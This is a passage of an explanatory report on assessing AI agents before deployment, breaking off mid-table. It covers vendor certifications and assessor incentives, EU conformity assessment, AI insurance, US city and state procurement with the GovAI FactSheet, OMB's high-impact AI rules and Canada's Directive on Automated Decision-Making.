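*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports a statistical test of a score called the ProofAgent Index. The index is the geometric mean of four marks out of 100, for behavior, context, compliance and governance (with equal weights, the fourth root of their product). A weak mark lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, an agent with three marks of 95 and one of 40 has an average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77. Because 77 may still look respectable, certain faults, such as a breach of the limits on tools, block release whatever the total.

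In tests on healthcare and finance tasks, the index separated higher-risk setups from lower-risk ones. However, the failures it predicted were on traps in ProofAgent's own testing tool, so the result does not show that the index predicts losses in real use. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.

### What a certificate attests

A retailer that doesn't want to apply any of these schemes can ask whether the vendor holds a certificate. The three it is most likely to encounter are SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which cover different things.

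SOC 2 is strictly a report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A retailer that reads the report on its AI agent's vendor might learn that the vendor promptly cancels the logins of staff who leave, but it would not learn how often the agent refunds the wrong customer.

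ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. To meet it, a company sets objectives, assesses risks and effects on people, and documents why it chose its controls. A company can do all of this and still sell an agent that makes too many mistakes for a particular shop to use.

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), applies to a specific product. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (Ada makes customer service agents), certification involves quarterly red teaming (simulated attacks) and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, says the tests include thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, according to Sensiba, an audit firm provisionally accredited to assess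 against it.

Of the three, AIUC-1 comes closest to the retailer's question, but the retailer should check which product the certificate covers. A certificate for the vendor's refund agent would not cover its sales agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in a public registry, says a vendor with several agents typically has the riskiest one assessed first. The assessment usually takes four to eight weeks.

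The retailer will also have the refund agent use its own payment system and refund policy, which the testers did not see. If the vendor changes the model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before the next test. An agent that resists thousands of attacks may still misread honest complaints, so the retailer still needs its own pilot. City buyers who rely on vendors' certificates also need to check what the certificates don't cover.

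### Who pays the assessor

With AIUC-1, as with SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor normally chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. An assessor that fails many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation bodies and professional rules limit leniency, but buyers who see only the badge cannot tell a demanding assessor from a lenient one.

AIUC has more roles than an ordinary certifier. According to the security specialist Zeltser, it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's own team also looks for gaps at the start and helps the vendor close them. This help probably makes the product safer, but it also means AIUC certifies work it advised on.

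Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. This argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps rather than passing to other insurers, and on how many certified vendors buy the insurance. If a vendor bought only the certificate, AIUC would earn a fee without being exposed to losses.

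The auditors also have an interest in the standard's success. Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against AIUC-1, also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and markets the two together. Its chief executive praised the rigor of Fieldguide's testing in Fieldguide's own announcement. Praise from a firm that sells these audits adds little evidence beyond the certificate, though it doesn't show that Fieldguide fell short of the standard. A buyer would learn more from the full report, including the tests that the agent failed at first, and from the share of applicants that never pass.

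### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use. Article 43 sets out who assesses which systems, and in many cases the vendor may do the check itself. Amendments made in July 2026 changed when this requirement takes effect.

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
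|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit | The vendor | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The vendor, if it fully applies the EU's harmonized standards; otherwise an outside assessor | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

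The outside assessor is usually a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to do these assessments. The vendor pays it, so its incentives resemble those of a private certifier, though the government can withdraw the designation. A vendor that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that makes it legally responsible for the result. A company that buys hiring software with the EU's CE mark may therefore be relying on the vendor's own assessment.

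The amendments also give a role to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that the office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. With some exceptions, it will also be responsible for their conformity assessments. A hiring tool built on its developer's own model could therefore have a different assessor from a similar tool that a start-up builds on another company's model.

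The high-risk duties were originally due on August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards were not ready by then, which left companies unsure how to demonstrate conformity. The Commission had proposed to set the deadline only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Vendors of biometric systems would be affected most, because they cannot assess their own systems without harmonized standards.

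Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their vendors substantially modify them later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early, but it may not last long for agents, because rebuilding a product around a new model could count as a substantial modification.

None of this helps the retailer, because the Act does not list decisions about refunds for lost parcels as a high-risk use. Nobody has to assess the refund agent before it starts issuing refunds.

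### Insurers as gatekeepers

An insurer can block a deployment by refusing to cover it. If the retailer's policy excludes losses caused by AI, the finance director has to accept those losses, buy separate cover or keep the clerk. Such exclusions are becoming more common. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability, which applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Many older policies do not mention AI, so the insurer and the customer may not discover until after a loss that they disagree about whether it is covered.

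Other insurers have begun selling cover for AI. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it evaluates each model before insuring it. AIUC ties its cover for agents to certification. It assesses evidence including the vendor's policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures, and the results of simulated attacks.

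An underwriter can learn from such evidence that one agent is easier to trick than another. To set a price, the underwriter also needs to know how often insured agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Policies for agents are too new to have a long claims record, so insurers base prices largely on tests, judgment and experience with other software.

A short record without serious claims proves little. Suppose an insurer covers 300 agents for a year and receives no serious claims. The rule for clean pilots puts the upper bound on the rate of serious claims at 3/300, or 1% a year. If a serious claim costs $1 million, the expected loss per agent could be anything from almost nothing to $10,000 a year. If one insurer charged $2,000 and another $12,000, the claims record would not show which price was wrong.

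That calculation treats the 300 agents as independent, but many of them may run on the same model and fail together. If one flaw led to claims on 100 of the 300 policies, the insurer would owe $100 million, while a year's premiums at $10,000 per policy would bring in $3 million. An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for any single cause, but its customers would then have the least cover when one failure hits many of them at once.

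For the refund agent, the operating limits matter more than insurance against wrong payments, because the $200 cap keeps mistaken refunds to a sum the retailer can bear. A leak of customers' records could cost far more. Before the agent gets access to those records, the finance director should ask the insurer to state in writing whether the retailer's policies cover a leak caused by an AI agent, and whether the retailer must report a change of model to keep that cover.

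## City and state buyers and what vendors tell them

American cities buy most of their AI from vendors, under the same purchasing rules that cover ordinary goods such as pencils and school buses. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves. The researchers found interviewees through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented, so the many small towns with no AI specialist may check the AI they buy less than these cities did.

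### How a city buys AI

In formal procurement, a city publishes a request for proposals, and vendors reply in writing. In one city, about ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the vendor's project plan, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. The city and the winning vendor then negotiate a contract, and in some cities the council must approve it.

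Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. A company can run a pilot before deciding, but these cities often committed their money first. Several employees regretted a contract's terms after the AI caused harm. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Much AI arrives by other routes.

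| Route | How it works | What the city may skip |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative or "piggyback" contract | The city adopts a deal that another government negotiated | Its own bidding and contract terms |
| Purchasing card | An employee buys a tool that costs less than a set limit | Bidding, negotiation and sometimes any review |
| Free or donated tool | An employee signs up online, or a company or university gives the tool away | The same steps |
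| New feature in existing software | A vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses | Any decision about the AI |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal bidding. They base this on what employees told them, not on a count of purchases. A count of state contracts suggests a similar pattern. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, examined a 2023 collection of more than 600 state AI contracts and found that over four in five came through ValuePoint, a program in which one state runs the bidding and negotiates terms that other governments can adopt. Someone reviewed those purchases, but without considering how each later buyer would use the AI.

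A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that spending limits use price as a measure of risk, to direct scrutiny to the riskiest projects. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. The IT leader who described the incident said the department often learned of cheap purchases only after colleagues had made them.

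Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. The review worked best where the reviewer could reject a purchase. In one city where the review was mandatory, an official asked a vendor for basic performance figures. The vendor said they were proprietary, and the official rejected the purchase. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

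The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started in 2023, had about 150 members at its public launch in March 2024. By April 2026 it had 900 and was becoming an independent nonprofit, according to StateScoop, a news site on state technology. San José's Digital Privacy Office now approves low-risk AI systems without delay, while high-risk ones go through an impact assessment, security and privacy reviews, testing and continued monitoring.

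Governments can also now buy AI tools more easily without a separate negotiation. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools to State* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a June agreement that offers Anthropic's Claude to state and local agencies at half price. California also reached a statewide agreement for ChatGPT on December 4, and OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* describes that agreement as open to local governments. A city that buys through either agreement still has to decide what its staff may use the tool for.

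### The GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition grew out of vendors' reluctance to answer questions. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, companies hesitated when San José asked about privacy and their use of data, and staff in other governments had met the same response. The coalition's members decided to ask together, using a standard form called the AI FactSheet.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors 23 open-ended questions, including what the system is for, what data they trained and tested it on, how well it performs, under what conditions it performs poorly, and whether anyone has independently studied its accuracy or bias.

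No general law requires a vendor to fill in the form. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to fill one in for each AI system they intend to sell to governments, and San José requires one for high-risk systems. Some cities copy selected questions into their requests for proposals, and others use the answers to prepare for a first meeting. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. It checks mainly that each form is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate or good enough.

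An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, includes a sample from a fictitious vendor of software that classifies sounds. The sample lists the public dataset used for testing, three performance scores, and figures for the system's performance under two kinds of attack. It also discloses that nobody has evaluated one likely source of bias.

The form is better suited to software that produces text or predictions than to agents. It has a question about whether a person can override the system's outputs, but none about which actions the system may take before anyone sees them. A city water department that wanted an agent to refund billing errors would have to ask separately about payment limits, logins and how to stop the agent.

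### What 39 vendors disclosed

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the 39 FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, some public and some restricted. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Each answer gets 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial disclosure and 3 for substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each form separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

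Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. On intended use and its limits, 16 of the 39 scored a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1, ten scored a 2 and seven scored a 3. One vendor of software that recognizes objects on city streets wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods." A vendor that scored a 2 said its permit-review tool was trained on past project files from city permitting departments, but did not name the cities.

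Answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, and 18 of those named a metric, such as accuracy, without a number. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used publicly available data, so buyers could not repeat them or compare two products on the same test. No vendor earned a 3, which required it to give its method and results, identify who ran the test and explain when it retests.

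One of the better answers came from the vendor of a chatbot for office staff, which reported precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. The vendor deserves credit for publishing a figure below its own target, but the figure is of little use to a buyer. It could come from 35 correct answers out of 44, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, or from 1,590 out of 2,000, with a margin of less than two. Neither test would show how the chatbot handles questions about a city's own leave policy.

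Other vendors answered the performance question by citing a business benefit. One claimed that its product cut the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That would be useful for a police chief or a housing director to know, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

The scores measure disclosure, so a vendor with a poor FactSheet may still have a good product. Kuehnert and colleagues also acknowledge that matching the rubric to the form's questions took judgment. But these vendors had volunteered for a transparency program, so vendors that did not join may well disclose even less.

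### Why the answers are thin

Vendors fear that competitors will read what they write. Public-records laws let outsiders request documents that a government holds, and the coalition warns on its form that it may publish the answers. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed," referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Another said it would leave out its methods because they gave it an advantage over competitors. Vendors, especially small firms without lawyers to vet each sentence, also worried about legal risk.

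Many vendors also build on another company's model and cannot find out what data it was trained on. Several suggested adding standard answers for the common models, since many products use the same few.

These reasons explain missing training data details better than missing error rates. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to describe the training data, but it can still test its own product and report the results. An error rate reveals little about prompts or methods, but a vendor that admits to 8% errors may lose a sale to one that promises "high accuracy." In one case described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a seller of translation software called its accuracy figure proprietary during a competitive bid, even though the agency had to compare it with other bidders. If every bidder had to report the same measure, honest vendors would no longer be at a disadvantage.

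The public registry adds to the problem because vendors use it to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. A company has little reason to list its product's failures in an entry that may be a customer's first look at the product.

Even if vendors gave better answers, many buyers would not know how to judge them. A privacy manager told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for statistics but could not say what values were acceptable. Employees of another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false information with the vendor. Some agencies rely instead on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, which give little information about how often a product errs.

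The law may also limit what buyers can ask vendors. In a question-and-answer document from the GovAI Coalition, someone from Portland wrote that, according to the city's procurement staff, vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fair treatment of vendors.

### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that governments expect the wrong thing of the FactSheet, and that its main value is in starting a relationship in which vendors disclose more over time. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. A buyer can then ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it "felt safe in the relationship." In techbetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, who worked on the study, advises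 agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to open a conversation, not by whether it establishes the product's quality.

A city can use the forms' answers on intended use to decide which vendors are worth meeting. Vague answers are also useful because they show where to ask more questions, provided someone has the time and knowledge to ask them.

The evidence that conversation produces better disclosure is weaker. It comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and Kuehnert and colleagues did not track whether vendors later supplied the missing test results. The earlier city interviews give reason for doubt, because employees did ask follow-up questions and vendors often refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train on the city's data. Rebecca's conversation differed in that she could end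 it by refusing to buy.

Vendors may not be much franker outside the public registry either, since public-records laws can also cover emails to a city. A vendor might speak more freely on the phone, but then the city has no written answer to hold it to. And when an employee buys a tool with a purchasing card or signs up for a free account, they usually accept the vendor's standard terms without talking to anyone.

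Kuehnert and colleagues accept much of this. They advise cities not to rely on the FactSheet for technical evaluation, and the coalition not to base a quality certification on it alone. They want independent audits, pilots or system tests alongside it. A FactSheet can still help a city decide which vendor to test.

### Shared tests, certification and contract terms

Governments could share the work of testing AI tools. New York's counties have a shared website, the GovAI Trustmark platform, where officials score tools on a common weighted scale and read peer-reviewed evaluations by other officials. It launched fully in May 2026, according to *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard*, an account by CAI, the contractor that helped build it. If one county spends 40 hours on an evaluation that 19 others also use, the work averages two hours per county. The results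 carry over best for tasks that differ little between places, such as transcribing meetings. A chatbot that answers well from one county's web pages may do badly with another's, so the second county would still have to test it on its own pages.

In March, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced that its AI center and the federal government's purchasing agency would prepare guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

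City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted someone else to vet products for them. Certification would give that work to outside experts, and California has moved in that direction. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors within 120 days. Vendors would attest to and explain their policies (Ropes & Gray, *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework*, 2026). These policies cover subjects including illegal content, bias and civil rights (Morgan Lewis, *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement*, 2026). A signed attestation exposes a vendor to more legal risk than a FactSheet does, but it is still the vendor's own account. The order also does not apply to existing contracts (Akin Gump, *Executive Order N-5-26*, 2026).

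In September, Newsom signed legislation that sets up a framework for certifying independent organizations that review AI models and systems for safety risks, and that regulates AI auditors' independence and integrity, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) adds that the state will keep a registry of auditors. A city could use the registry to find a qualified tester, but a safety review of a model would not show whether an agent calculates the water department's refunds correctly.

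The city needs a contract that gives it the right to test. Kim and Kesari found that few state contracts include much on such rights. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and 77% were boilerplate. Provisions on transparency, such as audit rights, made up 5.3%, and those on fairness and accountability, including bias testing, made up 2.4%. That 2.4% is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts had none on fairness and accountability.

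From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The contract for the system had no meaningful provision for independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari put the system's false-positive rate at 93%. If that means 93% of accusations were wrong, a clerk who checked 20 at random would have expected to find 18 or 19 mistakes. That check would have taken only days, although a contract clause providing for audits would have helped only if someone had used it.

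Kim and Kesari propose standard AI clauses, reviews that depend on risk, and a fact sheet that vendors must supply to win or renew a contract. Under their proposal, no contract would be renewed without a test. They also want shorter contracts, because the state contracts in the 2023 collection ran for seven years on average, long enough for a vendor to replace its model many times. The GovAI Coalition's template contract already has terms that let governments monitor and audit performance, but most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important.

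The most useful clause would require a test on the buyer's own cases. The water department could take 300 old billing disputes, have experienced staff agree on the right outcomes, and keep those answers from the vendor. Each bidder's agent would work through the same disputes in a sandbox. Describing the test in the published request and applying it to every bidder might also ease the fairness concern raised in Portland, though the city's lawyers would have to confirm that. If an agent got all 300 right, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1%, provided the old disputes resembled new ones. The contract should require the vendor to repeat the test with fresh cases whenever it changes the model.

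A small city may not be able to insist on a right to test. Johnson and colleagues heard repeatedly from employees who felt they had no leverage over vendors, particularly when the AI was part of software the city could not do without. A state negotiating a cooperative contract has more bargaining power, and if it secures a right to test, every government that adopts the contract gets that right too. The contract would not cover free tools that employees sign up for, so a city also needs a rule that requires review of AI tools regardless of price.

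## Government rules for consequential uses in the United States and Canada

The American and Canadian federal governments base their rules on the decisions that software affects, regardless of its price. A city that reviews software by price will miss free tools that employees sign up for online. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told American agencies to adopt AI faster, but to take extra precautions where its output could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and a companion memorandum covers purchasing terms.

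Suppose an agency pays repair grants to people whose homes have flooded. It wants an AI agent to read each application, compare it with photographs and property records, and recommend whether to pay. The official in charge has to determine whether this use is high-impact and, if so, what the agency must do before the agent starts.

### Which uses are high-impact

High-impact AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, on access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, and on health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. It includes no threshold for how much weight an output must carry to count as a principal basis.

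If caseworkers pay whenever the flood agent recommends payment and open the file only when it recommends refusal, its output is a principal basis for every payment. If the agent only checks that each form has a signature, its output probably isn't a principal basis for the decision. Classification is harder when the agent condenses a 60-page file into one page and a caseworker decides from that page. The summary determines most of what the caseworker knows, but the agency could argue that the caseworker's judgment is the real basis for the decision.

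A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human approver doesn't by itself remove it from the category. Autonomy doesn't by itself make a use high-impact either. A tool that scores prisoners for parole may be high-impact even though it takes no action, while an agent that refunds campsite fees without asking anyone may not be.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, moving vehicles that could injure people, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, hiring federal staff and deciding who gets federal benefits. The flood agent would probably fall under the benefits category.

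The list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of these areas, so officials must first decide most of what the presumption is supposed to establish. An official who thinks the flood agent merely assists caseworkers could conclude that the presumption never applied. The memorandum requires officials to put their reasons in writing when they decide that a use in a listed category is not high-impact, but an official who reads the list narrowly may never do so.

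### What an agency must do first

For a high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for the staff who operate the system, human oversight, an appeals process, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

Agencies often cannot inspect a vendor's code, model or training data, but they must still test the system. They can either send it queries and study the answers or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The first method is stronger because in the second the vendor sees the test data and runs the test. Vought separately encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. To use the first method, the flood agency could set aside 600 old applications with settled outcomes and send them through the vendor's service.

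The agency justifies the system in a written impact assessment, which covers the data behind the system, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The assessment must also compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Most of the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed had not made that comparison. To make it, the flood agency might have to measure how often its caseworkers wrongly refuse a grant today, which it may never have done.

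Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. The agency must show these comments to the person who accepts the risk, but the memorandum doesn't give the reviewer power to stop the deployment. The reviewer is also not independent of the agency, whose leaders may have promised to use more AI.

The assessment ends when an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Vought wants agencies to place this authority at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to give it to officials who answer for the program's results. The head of the flood program knows the work and will face complaints if grants go to the wrong people, but also has a backlog to clear and so has more reason than most to sign.

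The memorandum requires human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. It does not require a person to approve every action. Its example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for approval. A fail-safe might suspend the flood agent's work if the share of refusals suddenly doubled.

Where appropriate, agencies must give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies may extend an existing appeals process to do this. Appeals can correct wrongful refusals if applicants know enough to object, but they don't catch wrongful approvals, because the recipients have no reason to appeal.

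The memorandum does not set a maximum error rate. One agency could complete all seven practices and accept one wrong refusal in 20, while another with a similar system allowed no more than one in 1,000.

### Pilots, waivers and determinations

An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and time, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. People must also be able to opt in or out when possible. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length, so a year-long pilot in one flooded state could decide thousands of grants.

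A waiver exempts a particular system from one or more practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

The third way is to determine that a use in one of the listed categories is not high-impact. An appropriate official sends the reasons to the chief AI officer, who must show them to OMB on request and may reverse the decision at any time. The agency must publish a summary, as it does for a waiver. A determination exempts the use from all seven practices but needs no annual certification, so its conditions are less strict than those for waiving a single practice.

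### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had a year to document the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported a wide range of responses in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
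| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
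| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Ended no uses for noncompliance; its inventory did not sort uses by risk |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop published its report in April |

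Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do. Its 90 uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four systems, which suggests that the deadline had some effect, although FedScoop does not report whether those systems performed badly or only lacked paperwork.

Homeland Security's silence was more worrying because its agents use an AI app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and try to identify them by searching a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, did not accept that as an excuse, because the department had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, when the Biden administration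 issued the previous version of the rules.

Hardly any agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy reported one, in which its chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed the waiver.

### What OMB's inventory counts

Later in April, OMB published a combined inventory of how agencies used AI in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the inventory lists about 3,600 uses, of which 12%, or roughly 430, are high-impact. Agencies had presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not.

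Press figures can seem to conflict because they cover different sets of uses. The 3,600 uses include plans, pilots and retired systems (about 9% of the total), but exclude those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Veterans Affairs has more than half of the 430 high-impact uses, or over 200, but it reported compliance only for the 90 in deployment. Energy has the fourth-highest number of high-impact uses, but only two were deployed when it removed their labels. Figures also vary by date, because agencies began publishing their own inventories in January and several changed them around the deadline.

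Without NASA, the number of reported uses rose by about 50% rather than 70%. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects that it had previously left out.

Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified their share of the 110 exclusions by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI usually informs a person who then decides, so how much it contributed can be very hard to measure. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making process.

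### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took the narrower view in a memo of August 27, 2026. Hiring and pre-employment screening are on OMB's list, and OPM thought their inclusion had made agencies too cautious. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded four uses are generally not high-impact: creating job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer, and analyzing hiring figures.

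OPM's reasoning depends on what the official does with the AI's output. If the official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, OPM holds that these steps "supply the decision's own justification," so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use, which is consistent with M-25-21.

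Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. An AI tool could strongly affect who gets a job by assessing, summarizing and recommending candidates, without anyone having to test it first or monitor it for harm. A high-impact label would require the safeguards but, as OPM points out in its own memo, would not prevent an agency from using such a tool.

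OPM's condition is hard to meet without giving up most of the time an AI tool saves. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI tool ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 20 applications. The agency rejects the other 380 applicants because of the ranking, and no one has independently reviewed them. By OPM's reasoning, the tool's output was a principal basis for those rejections. The official could avoid this by reading all 400 applications, but at six minutes each that would take 40 hours, and the ranking would save little time.

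### Canada's wider scope

Canada's test is close to the one Friedler preferred. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only provides a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees along the way.

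If a Canadian department ran the flood program, the directive would cover both the agent that recommends payment and the agent that only summarizes the file, but not software that checks for missing fields, which the guide classifies as clerical work. The directive explicitly covers a tool that screens résumés and passes the best candidates to an interview, whether or not a hiring manager reviews its selections.

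The two countries also treat pilot projects and rule-based software differently. Canada's directive covers a pilot project as soon as its output contributes to decisions about real clients, whereas an American one can be exempt. The directive also covers systems that follow human-written rules, if those rules replace or assist human judgment. M-25-21 excludes systems whose behavior is defined only by human-written rules, even if they deny someone a benefit.

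The directive doesn't bind the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also exempts systems that departments built or bought before April 2020, until a department significantly modifies them. Upgrading a system's analytical capabilities counts as a significant modification, but routine retraining does not. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide review board for an exception, once the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request.

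### How Canada scores a system

Canada sorts systems into four levels, rather than into high-impact and everything else. A department determines a system's level by answering a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures that reduce it. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final result.

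The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether the system exercises judgment, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and how long they could last. It also includes questions about whether fraudsters might target the system and whether its training data represent the people it serves.

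The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The mitigation questions give a separate score of at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The table scores a Canadian version of the flood agent, which recommends to an officer either payment or refusal. The maximums come from the current questionnaire, but the agent's points are assumed.

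| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Flood agent |
|---|---|---|---|
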